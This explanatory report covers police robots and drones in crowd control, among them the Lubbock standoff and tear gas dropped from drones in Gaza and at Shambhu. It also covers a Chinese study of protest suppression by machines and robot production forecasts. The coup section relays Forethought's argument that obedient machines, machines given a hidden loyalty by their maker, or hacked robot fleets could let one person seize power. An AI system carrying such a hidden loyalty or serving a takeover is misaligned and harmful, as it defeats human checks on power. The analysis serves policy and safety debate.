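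Even a low error rate can produce many false matches in a crowd. If a robot scanned 100,000 faces a day and wrongly matched one in a thousand to a wanted person, it would send officers after 100 innocent people every day. Facial recognition has already led to wrongful arrests in the United States (Tokson, 2025, *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance*).

Tokson also lists American police forces that use robots. New York's police have two Boston Dynamics robot dogs with an arm that can open doors, and police in cities including Los Angeles, Honolulu, Miami and Houston have used the same kind. New York's police also deployed a 400-pound (180 kg) cone-shaped robot on wheels, with cameras and 16 microphones. About a dozen other police departments had the same model in 2025.

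Some American trials have ended early. New York's police started testing the cone-shaped robot in the Times Square subway station in September 2023 and withdrew it about five months later. Officers had to accompany it, and it couldn't use the stairs. The police also gave up a robot dog in 2021 after public criticism, but the city bought the current pair two years later.

In Singapore, public agencies tested two wheeled robots called Xavier for three weeks in 2021. The robots looked for problems such as smoking in prohibited areas and badly parked bicycles, and alerted officers. In April 2025, Thai police used a robot with cameras and facial recognition at a New Year festival in Nakhon Pathom. None of these robots was meant to restrain people.

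### Reconnaissance and bomb disposal

Robots are most clearly useful where an officer might be shot or blown up. An operator can drive one into a building and look through its cameras while officers stay outside, so if it triggers a bomb, the police lose the robot and no officer is hurt.

More than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams (police units for armed standoffs) have robot dogs, according to a Bloomberg count cited in HuffPost Greece's *Ρομποτικοί σκύλοι στην υπηρεσία της ασφάλειας*. The article also reports that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement plans to spend $1 million to $2 million on remotely operated Spot robots from Boston Dynamics, to inspect buildings before its officers go in. At the article's estimate of about $75,000 each, this would buy 13 to 26 robots, but the real number would be lower because the budget also has to cover equipment.

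In 2021, police in Levelland, Texas, sent robots into a house where a gunman had barricaded himself. Officers then used gas to drive him out and took him into custody, AP reports. One officer had died and four had been wounded in the standoff, so the police didn't want to go in first.

### The Lubbock standoff

The closest thing to an arrest by a robot happened in Lubbock, Texas, in September 2024. Officers went to a hotel to detain a man wanted for a parole violation. He locked himself in his room and fired at them. According to KFI AM 640's *Texas Man Shoots At Police Robot; Robot Dodges Bullet, Teargases Him* (2024), a police sniper shot him, but he still had a gun, so the police sent in a bomb-disposal robot.

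According to Counter-IED Report's *Texas*, the man then threw what looked like a sheet over the robot to stop it from shooting tear gas into his room. The operator shook the sheet off and released the gas. Several minutes later the man crawled out through the broken window, and the operator drove the robot onto him, pinning him to the ground. Officers then moved in and arrested him, tech360.tv reports. The standoff lasted nearly two hours.

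A sniper had already wounded the man, an operator controlled the robot, and officers made the arrest, so TheBlaze was wrong to write that the robot had "singlehandedly incapacitated" him. The case shows that a remotely driven robot can keep one weakened person on the ground until officers arrive. It also shows how easily someone can cover a robot's cameras, though the sheet didn't work for long.

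Pinning someone under a robot is a crude way to detain them because it presses with its weight until the operator moves it, while an officer can ease their grip when the person stops struggling or can't breathe. A robot of about 113 kg resting entirely on a person's chest would press with roughly 1,110 newtons, the smaller of the two fatal loads that Still lists. In a crowd, the operator would also have to avoid driving over other people.

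### Drones at protests

Police use drones mainly to watch. Shenzhen had eight specialised police drone units in 2024, for tasks such as patrolling, monitoring traffic and locating drug trafficking, according to Wang (2024). A drone can be above a crowd within minutes and show whether people at the back are still pushing forward, which an officer in the front line cannot see. But as at the Love Parade, a good view doesn't help much unless somebody recognises the danger and reports it.

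Police in several countries, including China and Spain, also used drones with loudspeakers in 2020 to tell people to stay at home during the pandemic. Such a drone could have helped on the Duisburg ramp, which had no working loudspeakers. Its loudspeaker would have had to be louder than the crowd and the drone's propellers, and someone would still have had to know where to send people.

Israel's military was the first to use drones to drop tear gas on protesters, in March 2018. Daily Pakistan's *Israel drops tear gas on Palestinians using drones for the first time* (2018) describes people running blindly after a drone dropped canisters on a protest by about 200 people at the Gaza border. According to Lethal in Disguise, a website about crowd-control weapons, the drones in Gaza gassed peaceful protesters, including children and older people, along with violent ones, and Israeli police began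 using drones this way inside Israel in 2022.

In February 2024, police in the Indian state of Haryana dropped tear gas from drones on farmers at the Shambhu border crossing who were trying to march to Delhi. A farmer told Scroll that at first nobody understood where the shells were coming from, because the noise of the crowd drowned out the drone. According to Outlook India, Amnesty International said that drones should not dispense tear gas at all, because they can expose people to too much of it, cause panic, and stop them from finding the best way out.

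It is hard to say how many people these drones have injured. Middle East Eye's *Drones over Gaza* (2018) reported that gas grenades dropped from above caused injuries, panic and death during protests in May 2018, but soldiers also fired live ammunition at the Gaza protests that year and killed about 200 people. Selsky (2023) reports that a study by Physicians for Human Rights and a network of civil liberties groups counted more than 119,000 people injured by tear gas and other chemical irritants worldwide between 2015 and 2023. Selsky mentions drones as an alarming development, but the total covers every way of delivering the chemicals, most of which don't involve a drone.

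A drone can make people leave a place, but it can't stand in their way. To push sideways, it has to tilt. If it stays at the same height, the horizontal force is

F = m × g × tan θ

where m is the drone's mass and θ is the angle of tilt. A 10 kg drone tilted by 30 degrees pushes with about 57 newtons, roughly a sixtieth of what five people produced in the experiment that Fruin cites. A person could simply shove the drone aside, although its propellers might cut them. Even long-endurance drones have to land after about two hours.

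A drone can follow a suspect and show officers where to go, but for the same reasons it can't detain the person, search them for a weapon or turn them over if they stop breathing.

### Which crowd-control tasks robots can do

No published account of these robots and drones describes a trial in which robots physically contained a crowd or arrested someone in the crowd. Tokson writes that some Chinese police robots knock suspects over or fire nets at them, but he gives no incident, location or number, so it is unclear whether any police force has used such a robot on a street or only shown it at an exhibition.

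The verdicts below apply to the eight tasks of crowd control.

| Task | What robots do today | Closest case | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observing | Done autonomously, in part | T2 recognising traffic violations | Work out what a crowd is doing and why |
| Communicating | Done autonomously, in part | T2 giving warnings and directions | Negotiate and calm people down |
| Directing movement | Done autonomously at traffic lights, demonstrated only at large events | T2 at junctions, humanoids at the Hangzhou Marathon | Choose routes, stop the inflow |
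| Holding a line | Not shown | None | Everything |
| Moving people | Done under remote control, only with tear gas | Drones in Gaza and at Shambhu | Guide people towards a safe exit |
| Detaining individuals | Done under remote control, only outside a crowd | Lubbock | Restrain, search and arrest |
| Giving first aid | Not shown | T2's button for calling the police | All treatment |
| Withdrawing | Not shown in a crowd | Shanghai's robots going to their charger | Decide when to leave, and leave together |

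In most of the tasks that robots do autonomously, a mistake is easy to correct. For example, a rider can ignore a mistaken warning about a helmet. Nobody has shown a robot holding a police line, where failing to open a gap in time could kill someone.

Robots do only part of the job of observing a crowd. The published results from Hangzhou cover helmets, stop lines and requests for directions, but not crowd density or the "pressure" that gave a warning at Mina. This gap should be easier to close than the others, since researchers have already calculated both measures from ordinary video. A camera on a balcony or a drone would usually measure them better than a robot 1.88 m tall, which can see little beyond the first few rows of a dense crowd.

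## Whether machines could replace the people who control crowds

Robots can't yet do most of what police do in a crowd, but a government might still want them there because, unlike police officers, machines built to obey can't refuse an order to hurt people.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop this worry in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from a research institute that studies the effects of advanced AI. They count as a coup both a takeover by soldiers and a head of state's gradual removal of the checks on his own power. The part of their argument that concerns force has four premises:

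1. Rulers depend on other people to use force for them.
2. Those people can refuse, which limits what rulers can do.
3. Machines that obey one person would remove this limit.
4. Such machines will become capable enough, and governments will deploy them.

If all four are true, one person could seize or keep control of a country without persuading any soldiers or police to help. The report is about AI that surpasses top human experts and controls robots that can fully replace soldiers, so the weakness of today's robots doesn't refute its argument. But machines will not acquire all the necessary abilities at once, and the order matters a great deal.

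### How many people a ruler needs

Rulers depend on people, but they may not need many. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview with Filan, Davidson draws on *Seizing Power*, a book by the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Singh argues that soldiers don't want to fight each other, so in a coup they side with whoever they expect to win. A minority can therefore succeed if everyone else believes it already has. Davidson suggests that 10% of a military could be enough if the other 90% do nothing.

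The cooperation of civilians matters too. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that returned power to civilians because so much of society was dissatisfied with it. He thinks very powerful AI could change this too, by doing the work of people who refuse to cooperate.

### When soldiers and police refuse

The best-known evidence on soldiers and police refusing orders comes from the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), they compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to remove a government, expel an occupier or win independence. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Campaigns were much more likely to succeed when members of the security forces changed sides or stopped obeying orders.

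The Philippine revolution of February 1986 is one of their cases. After a fraudulent election, the defence minister and the deputy chief of the armed forces broke with President Ferdinand Marcos and shut themselves in two military camps in Manila. Huge crowds filled the road outside. Marines in armoured vehicles stopped rather than drive through the people, an officer ordered to shell one of the camps delayed, and helicopter crews sent to attack the camp landed and joined the rebels. Marcos fled after four days.

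Driverless vehicles and pilotless helicopters might have carried out those orders. But the two men who began the revolt were senior leaders, and replacing the marines with machines would have left both men in place. To be safe from this kind of revolt, a ruler would have to automate command as well.

Later researchers have questioned the conclusions drawn from the 323 campaigns. Alexei Anisin argued in 2020 that the dataset left out some campaigns and classed others as nonviolent even though protesters had rioted. Chenoweth herself reported that only about a third of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded since 2010. If soldiers join the side they expect to win, as Singh's account of coups suggests, some defect because a campaign is already succeeding, so the correlation between defection and success overstates how much defections help.

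Rulers also have older ways to prevent refusal. In 2011, Bahrain's government put down mass protests with security forces that included many Sunni recruits from abroad, who had few ties to the mostly Shia protesters. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the demonstrators in Tiananmen Square, and other commanders went in without him. Refusal is therefore an unreliable check on rulers. It works when enough people refuse at once, and rulers have long chosen their forces to make that unlikely.

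### Whether machines would obey

Engineers could train a robot to obey the law rather than the ruler, and to refuse illegal orders such as an attack on a parliament. Forethought expects some pressure to build military machines this way but doubts that the pressure will be enough. Today's military AI follows instructions and leaves people to decide what is legal. A machine that could overrule its commander would need good legal judgement in situations where courts and politicians disagree, and many officers would not trust it to decide.

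Davidson and his colleagues also describe two routes that don't require anyone to approve a disloyal design. The company that builds the machines could give them a hidden loyalty, or an attacker could hack them. Hacking could also work against a ruler. Soldiers have to be persuaded one by one, but a single attack might work on a thousand robots if they run the same software.

Teleoperation complicates the argument because a robot's operator can refuse orders. But the operator sees the crowd on a screen, perhaps from another city, while the marines in Manila faced people who prayed and offered them food. A supervisor can also hand the controls to somebody else within seconds. These differences probably make refusal easier to overcome, though I know of no study that compares remote operators with troops on the scene.

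### Watching, deterring, killing and controlling

The claim that machines will become capable enough covers several abilities, and they need very different levels of robotics.

Watching people is the easiest part of crowd control to automate, because the machine doesn't have to touch anything. A camera on a pole, a drone or a slow wheeled robot can do it. Police in China and Dubai already use such machines, although officers still interpret the images.

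Deterring people requires a machine that looks able to hurt them. *Quadrupedal Robots on the Roof of the World*, an Indian analysis, reports that since 2024 the Chinese army has introduced modified robot dogs across its major formations in the west of the country, and describes the army's exercises with armed ones as a deliberate display. In July 2025, a Ukrainian brigade claimed that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its drones and ground robots. Those soldiers had just been under attack, so they had good reason to believe the threat, but a crowd that sees a robot fail to act may stop believing it.

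A robot needs less physical skill to kill someone than to make a bed. In 2016, after a gunman in Dallas shot five police officers dead, police killed him by driving a bomb-disposal robot up to him with an explosive charge. The robot needed no hands, legs or autonomy. China's army has shown robot dogs that can carry machine guns and grenade launchers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military reveals drone wolf pack capable of swarm operations*. Telling attackers from bystanders is much harder, but a ruler who doesn't care who dies doesn't need robots that can do that.

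Controlling people without killing many of them requires the most capable robots. They would have to do nearly everything that officers do in a crowd, including holding a line that can give way, gripping someone who struggles, and noticing that a person can't breathe. The closest thing to a machine built for this is Fuxi, a humanoid from the Chinese state arms company Norinco. Kyodo News, in a report relayed by the Ukrainian site Minfin, says it appeared with a shield and baton at a Beijing exhibition in August 2026. Its developers built it using data on the movements of armed police, and it can push people with the shield.

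Norinco describes a more modest robot, Fuxi. According to People's Daily Online's *NORINCO to debut Fuxi special-purpose humanoid robot* (2026), it can identify people and raise alerts on sentry duty, and a remote operator can steer it in real time with their own movements. The company's remote-control system is for humanoids of around 90 kg. A robot of that weight, standing still, would tip over if pushed with about 88 newtons, far less than a few people can exert together. A push can topple human officers too, but they step, lean on each other and give way together, and nobody has shown robots doing that against a real crowd.

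Machines that can watch and kill will be ready well before machines that can restrain people safely. This is worrying because a ruler who replaced the police with machines too early would have few options between doing nothing and shooting.

Mass killing is usually a poor way to govern, because a ruler needs people to work and the killing may drive away supporters. Forethought answers that AI could eventually do the work too. But that would require robots that can replace workers throughout the economy, and building them is a far larger task than arming a few thousand machines.

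### A Chinese plan for a protest without police

In April 2026, the South China Morning Post reported on a study led by Du Bo of the engineering university of the People's Armed Police, China's internal security force, and published in the journal *Command Control & Simulation*. Il Giornale's *Zero contatto fisico* describes the study's scenario, in which rumours of a military coup bring a crowd to a city square to storm government buildings. The study calls the place "New City", apparently meaning Taipei after unification with China.

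Drones, unmanned armoured vehicles and robot dogs then act in four stages:

1. Reconnaissance machines scan the crowd and identify the instigators.
2. Other machines form a moving barrier.
3. A third group broadcasts messages and jams communications.
4. Arrest machines seize the chosen people with nets and tasers.

The remaining protesters go home by themselves. No officer or soldier enters the square.

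Accounts differ on what people would still do. Il Giornale reports that remote supervisors set ethical limits but give no tactical orders, while TechRadar's *Robots are fighting wars and helping to quash riots* reports that a person would still decide on each arrest remotely. Under the arrangement TechRadar describes, that person could refuse an individual arrest.

The study describes a scenario rather than a trial. Drones can film a square, and a driverless vehicle can block a street, but nobody has publicly shown machines picking out and arresting people in a real crowd. According to Il Giornale, the main unsolved problem is telling a violent instigator from a panicking bystander. Suppose 20 people in a crowd of 10,000 are instigators, and the software finds 90% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 18 instigators and about 100 innocent people.

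It is also doubtful that the rest will leave quietly. Research on crowds suggests that arrests people see as unfair can unite them against the police. Jamming phones stops people from calling an ambulance or learning which exit is open. In a tightly packed crowd, a person who falls after a taser shock can trip others. Some security experts quoted in the Post thought unmanned forces could help the authorities avoid bloodshed. That could be true in an open square that people have room to leave, but at the densities measured in Duisburg, a moving barrier could crush people to death. A Beijing expert cited by the Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun said hackers could target the central AI system.

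### What ground robots have replaced in Ukraine

Ukraine offers the best evidence on whether robots can replace people who use force. Its ground robots carry supplies, evacuate the wounded and fire machine guns and rockets. TechRadar reports that the defence ministry planned to deploy 25,000 more in the first half of 2026 and aimed to move all frontline supplies by robot. Ukraine also claims to have captured a trench system using only robots.

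These machines mostly keep people out of danger, but people still have to steer, load, recover and repair them. The ministry's target is for 25,000 robots and doesn't specify how many people would work with them. If a fifth of the robots were working at any time, with two people for each, and every ten robots in the fleet needed one mechanic, they would occupy 12,500 people. Both staffing ratios are assumptions, and better autonomy would reduce the number of people operating each robot.

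Attacking a trench is also easier than controlling a protest, because soldiers may shoot the enemy fighters and don't have to take them by the arm or keep an exit open. The trench attack is therefore evidence about whether machines can kill and deter people, but provides little evidence about whether they can control crowds.

China's army seems to expect robots to work beside soldiers at first. Baptista reviewed more than 100 Chinese military and industry records for Reuters and found no evidence of an armed humanoid in an operational unit. In one 2025 study, Chinese military researchers modelled six robots helping troops to clear a building, with equipment they thought could be available in five to ten years. They did not specify how the robots would deal with civilians.

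### The people behind the machines

One reply to the coup argument is that machines need operators, mechanics and suppliers, and all of these people can refuse. Its strength depends on how many are needed. Take the cordon of 400 officers around 10,000 people, which would need about 490 robots with quick battery swaps. The table assumes one technician for every ten robots:

| Who holds the line | Officers or operators | Technicians | People who could refuse |
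|---|---|---|---|
| Human officers | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Robots with one operator each | 400 | 49 | 449 |
| Robots with one operator for every 20 | 20 | 49 | 69 |

Teleoperated robots would leave the ruler dependent on slightly more people than before. Autonomy would cut the number to about a sixth.

How quickly a refusal takes effect also depends on who refuses. An officer who won't advance stops the operation at once. If the mechanics walk out, the robots keep working until they break down, and a supplier's boycott may take months to have any effect. Mechanics and suppliers therefore might not prevent one night of violence, though they could make it hard to occupy a city for a year.

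However, a ruler doesn't have to get rid of every human helper, and most rulers can find 69 loyal people more easily than 400. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, each typically several hundred soldiers, when other forces didn't intervene. Humanoid production is still a limit, since China made only about 12,800 in 2025, according to the research institute MERICS. But a small force could use cheaper armed vehicles and drones instead.

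I find this answer convincing about seizing power and less so about governing.

A small force succeeds by making resistance look pointless to everyone else, and visible armed robots might do that even if they worked badly. But if the regular police and army opposed that force, the robots would face armed professionals. A few thousand machines also can't make millions of people work if they stop cooperating.

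### Rules on armed robots

The most direct rule for protests comes from the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights. Its General Comment 37 (2020) states that police at assemblies must never use fully autonomous weapons that can apply lethal force without meaningful human intervention. The comment interprets the treaty but isn't binding in itself, and China has signed the treaty without ratifying it. The wording also doesn't cover machines that fire nets or tasers. In 2016, two UN experts recommended that police use even remotely controlled force only with the greatest caution.

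A treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover crowd control. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a treaty by 2026. States have discussed it mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which applies to armed conflict and expressly excludes riots.

National rules vary. Baptista reports that the US military requires legal review and realistic testing of autonomous weapons, and that commanders must exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. China's defence ministry said in March 2026 that AI weapons should remain under human control. Neither position determines what police may do. The EU's AI Act restricts live facial recognition by police in public places, but it exempts military and national security uses and has no specific ban on armed police robots.

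In the United States, states and cities set many of the rules for police robots. North Dakota banned lethal weapons on police drones in 2015 but still allowed less-lethal ones. San Francisco's board of supervisors voted in November 2022 to let police kill with remotely controlled robots in extreme cases, then reversed the decision a week later after protests.

Six robot makers, including Boston Dynamics and China's Unitree, pledged in 2022 not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others do so. The Chinese army's modified robot dogs are Unitree's Go2 model, so a maker's pledge evidently doesn't bind whoever ends up with the robot.

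Most of these rules concern whether a person approves the use of force. Human approval protects people from a machine's mistakes, but not from a ruler whose loyal operator approves everything. Forethought instead proposes rules about command, under which governments would buy military AI from several suppliers and no single person would direct enough of it to stage a coup.

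## How fast robots could be built

If a robot that could do most manual jobs appeared tomorrow, it would replace few people at first, because manufacturers would have to build millions of them. Developers can copy software in hours, but every robot needs its own motors, gears, battery and time on a production line.

Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) examines what factories make now, how fast industries grew in past emergencies, and which factories and parts would run short. It assumes that people run the whole effort, without help from superintelligent AI or the robots themselves.

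### What factories make now

| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Time for output to double (2022–2025 trend) |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

If humanoid output doubled every six months for six years, it would rise from 16,000 robots a year to about 66 million. If each doubling took nine months instead, it would reach only about 4 million. Three years of data from such a small industry aren't enough to tell which rate is closer to the truth.

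Denain and Rivière also distrust the humanoid trend because most buyers want the robots for research or publicity. A university, for example, won't need thousands of humanoids. They find the quadruped trend more reliable because customers use quadrupeds for inspection and security.

Humanoid output has kept growing in 2026. Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, counted more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of the year and more than 16,000 in the third quarter, the latter according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000, which is 3.4 times the 2025 figure and implies a doubling time of about seven months.

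Other counts differ, as do descriptions of who is buying. Sellers' *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (2026) uses figures from the research firm IDC. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) uses figures from Smart Analytics Global, and Global Times' *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) uses figures from a Chinese industry committee.

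| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, first half of 2026 | What they were for |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | Over 70% industrial and commercial |
| Counterpoint | Over 22,000 | Over 60% entertainment, research and recording training data, 19% services, 13% manufacturing, 5% warehouses |
| IDC | Close to 25,000 | About 70% laboratories, schools, exhibitions and government data-collection centres, 30% real-world work |
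| Chinese industry committee | Over 40,000, from China alone | No breakdown |

The firms may disagree about which machines count as humanoids. Their figures differ even for the largest maker, AGIBOT, which shipped 9,700 robots according to Counterpoint and 8,400 according to Smart Analytics Global. Smart Analytics Global's 70% may include robots rented out to dance at events, which is also a commercial use. By Counterpoint's figures, factories and warehouses together received about 4,000 humanoids in six months.

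Those factory robots are arriving more slowly than Counterpoint expected. In August it predicted that more industrial pilots would turn into mass deployments before the end of 2026. By December it described factory and warehouse use as still at the proof-of-concept stage, and it now expects clearer growth in the first half of 2027. Most of the recent increase came from theme parks, shops and other places where robots serve visitors. The shipments are good evidence that companies can make tens of thousands of humanoids, but little evidence of how many of them employers would want.

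Government policy also affects demand. Fortune (2026) describes massive state support for Chinese humanoid start-ups, and some of the robots go to government data-collection centres. US regulators have blocked new authorisations for foreign-made robots since 28 July 2026 (IDC, *What Does the US Robotics Ban on Foreign Imports Really Mean?*, 2026). According to IDC, Chinese companies made about 95% of the humanoids produced in early 2026, so American buyers may have to wait for factories elsewhere.

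### What happened in past emergencies

If robots suddenly became useful for most manual work, orders would jump, which economists call a demand shock. Denain and Rivière looked for earlier demand shocks and compared annual output growth before and after each one.

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× | 2.2 |
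| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0× | 4.65× | 4.7 |
| Small attack drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11× | 1.32× | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0× | 1.7× | 1.7 |

They use a speed-up of 1.4 to 2.2, which leaves out the rubber and drone cases. Quadruped output now doubles every ten months, so it grows by a factor of 2.3 a year. Multiplying that factor by 1.4 gives 3.2, or a doubling every seven months, and multiplying it by 2.2 gives 5.1, or a doubling every five months.

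It is hard to know whether robot production would grow faster or slower than in these cases. A machine that could replace most manual workers would be worth far more to private investors than tanks were. But wartime governments could order car makers to build tanks, and few governments would order companies to build robots in peacetime. Even with that power and plenty of money, the United States took four years to build its synthetic rubber industry.

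### Factories and workers

The time it takes to build factories limits how soon new robots can be made. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think a determined company could build a robot factory in China in six to nine months. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more, but converting an existing car plant takes six to ten months.

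They estimate the factory space needed from RoboFab, the 70,000-square-foot factory where Agility Robotics makes its Digit robot. Agility's target is 10,000 robots a year. They assume it will reach 60% of that, which would roughly match a car factory's output per square foot. At this rate, making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, which they compare to 20 of Tesla's largest plants. Building the robot factories would take about 40,000 workers, and running them would take another 40,000 to 120,000.

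These numbers assume that RoboFab meets a target it is far from reaching. It currently makes 150 to 500 robots a year, and would have to make 12 to 40 times as many on the same factory floor. The staffing figures are also optimistic. RoboFab plans to employ 500 people, and at the same number of people per square foot, 110 million square feet would need nearly 800,000. Larger factories usually need fewer people per product, so the true number is probably lower, but it could be well above 120,000. The workforce would still be small by the standards of the car industry, and hiring it shouldn't be the main difficulty.

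### Why gears are the tightest limit

Most robot parts are plentiful. The world makes 7 billion cameras and 31 billion miniature sensors a year, so even a million humanoids would hardly affect the supply. Servo motors, precision screws and torque sensors would become scarce only at one to five million humanoids a year.

Reducers would run out first. A reducer is the precision gear between a motor and a joint that trades speed for turning force, and a humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. Dividing the world's yearly output of each type by the number in one robot gives the largest possible number of robots:

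| Type of reducer | Typical place | World output a year | Number per humanoid | Humanoids a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | Thighs and other load-bearing joints | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal | Elbows | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave | Wrists and fingers | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

Supplies of planetary and cycloidal reducers would run out at the same number of humanoids, so makers would have to expand both. The real limit is lower than 500,000 because the calculation assumes that every reducer in the world goes into humanoids. Quadrupeds alone probably used over 300,000 planetary reducers in 2025, at about four per robot.

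The limit of about 500,000 humanoids a year is also close. If output started at about 50,000 a year and doubled every six months, it would reach the limit in less than two years.

These calculations assume a robot with simple hands, and dexterous hands would make the shortage worse. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Actuators become new battleground in humanoid robot race* (2026) reports that Tesla's Optimus uses 28 actuators (powered joints with a motor and a reducer) and that Elon Musk expects future versions to have more than 50. Denain and Rivière give a much higher count for the current Optimus, roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and think such designs could triple the number of reducers per robot.

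If a robot had 50 more finger joints and each used a strain wave reducer, it would need 62 reducers instead of 12. The world's 12 million reducers would then be enough for only about 194,000 robots. The real number may be even lower, because finger gears are much smaller than the ones most suppliers make.

But designers can reduce the demand for finger gears. Global Times' *Mature component ecosystem fuels China's robotics boom* (2026) describes some new hands with motors that drive the finger joints directly. Many warehouse jobs don't need fingers at all, and Physical Intelligence's robots have turned keys with simple grippers. A shortage of finger gears would therefore mostly delay robots meant for delicate work.

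Reducer makers can also expand. The gears are demanding to make because they must be accurate to within micrometres, but they don't need the clean rooms that computer chips do. Denain and Rivière expect output to quadruple by 2030 on present plans, and think a demand shock could raise it 10- to 30-fold. A forecast by China Insights Consultancy is consistent with this. The firm expects Chinese shipments of strain wave reducers for robots to rise from 1.4 million in 2025 to 20.7 million in 2030, according to Global Times' *China updates standards for key robot component amid rising demand* (2026). At 12 per robot, the 2030 shipments would be enough for 1.7 million humanoids if no other robots used any.

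### A demand shock at the end of 2027

Denain and Rivière combine these pieces in a scenario. Growth in humanoid output slows, and by the end of 2027 factories are making about 200,000 a year, a rate that doubles every nine months. Robots then become good enough to do most manual work, and orders surge.

Past emergencies suggest that output would reach 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. The study's count of factories and parts gives lower numbers, because companies would spend much of 2028 building factories, leaving only about two years of full-speed production. By that count, 1.5 to 3 million a year is clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million is plausible if reducer supply grows quickly. More than 15 million would take unusual luck, and probably robots with simple hands.

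The lower range is a cautious estimate. If output kept doubling every nine months, without any shock, it would rise from 200,000 to 3.2 million robots a year over those three years. Reaching 3 million a year therefore wouldn't require anything like a wartime effort, but it would require buyers and roughly six times as many planetary and cycloidal reducers as the world makes now.

These figures are yearly production rates at the end of 2030, and fewer robots than that would exist by then. If output grew at a constant percentage rate from 200,000 to 10 million a year, factories would have made about 7.5 million robots over the three years.

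### Ten million robots as a workforce

A robot that works at 40% of human speed for 20 hours a day does as much as a person working eight hours (0.4 × 20 = 8). The Kuavo humanoids at ZhaoFeng work at about that speed, and Agility claims close to those hours for Digit 5, but nobody has shown a large fleet doing both. Ten million such robots would replace 10 million workers, or 14 million if the robots worked seven days a week and people worked five.

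The International Labour Organization estimates that about 3.6 billion people are employed worldwide. Ten million workers are 0.3% of that total, and robots working at full human speed would raise the share to 0.7%. Even the upper end of the Epoch study's plausible range would therefore change total employment very little in the first year. The effect on particular jobs could still be large, because companies would use the robots where they save the most money.

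### A billion robots a year from car factories

In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reaches a number a hundred times higher. He also assumes that robots can replace workers. He thinks they would eventually cost under $1 an hour to run, so buyers might want a billion a year, and he asks whether the car industry could supply them.

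His estimate is based on weight. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, at roughly 1,500 kg each, or 135 billion kg in total. A humanoid weighs about 80 kg. If factories could turn half of their capacity for making cars into capacity for making robots, they could produce

0.5 × 135 billion / 80 = 840 million robots a year

Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks it could happen in under five years, but warns it could take much longer. If output only doubled every year, growing from 10,000 to a billion would take 17 years.

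The difference from the Epoch study comes mainly from the assumption that a kilogram of robot is as easy to make as a kilogram of car. Much of a car's weight is steel panels, seats and glass, while an 80 kg humanoid contains dozens of precision joints. A billion humanoids of the kind in the Epoch study would need 6 billion planetary reducers, or 2,000 times the present output. With 2 kWh batteries, they would also take all the batteries the world now makes. Car factories could supply the buildings, the workers and some of the machines, but not these parts.

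In a comment that Todd posted with the article, a reader makes a similar objection, arguing that the supply of materials usually limits a factory more than the building does, that every robot would need a long calibration, and that going from laboratory to mass production would take 20 years. The reader is right about supply but assumes a robot with 240 separate movements, far more than Optimus has. Companies already make tens of thousands of humanoids a year, so 20 years looks too pessimistic.

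Tesla is now trying Todd's idea on one line. It cleared the Model S and Model X production line at Fremont, California, in 46 days and installed equipment meant to build a million Optimus robots a year, according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*. The first robots came off the line in the autumn of 2026. Musk expects it to take at least a year to reach 20,000 a week, or about a million a year.

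Tesla cleared the factory quickly, but *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026) reports that the company still has to sort out about 10,000 parts and production details, and that it hasn't solved problems with the hands and the supply of rare-earth magnets from China. According to MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage* (2026), Musk told shareholders that making Optimus at scale is much harder than building prototypes, and that he expects Tesla to be producing a useful robot at that scale around the end of 2027.

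These are Tesla's own targets, and Fortune reports that the company shipped at most a few hundred humanoids in 2025. Making a million a year by early 2028 would be strong evidence that converted car plants can make robots quickly, though that rate would still be a thousandth of Todd's figure.

### What superintelligence might change

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo roughly agrees with Todd about what would happen if people did the planning. He guesses that with wartime urgency, output could grow about tenfold a year and reach a billion robots in five years. The fastest wartime case in the Epoch study averaged only 4.65-fold growth a year.

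Kokotajlo thinks that if superintelligent AI directed the work and governments waived the usual rules, annual robot production could reach a billion within about one year. He calls these numbers wild guesses. Todd is more cautious and guesses that superintelligence would make the build-up 2 to 10 times faster than anything in history.

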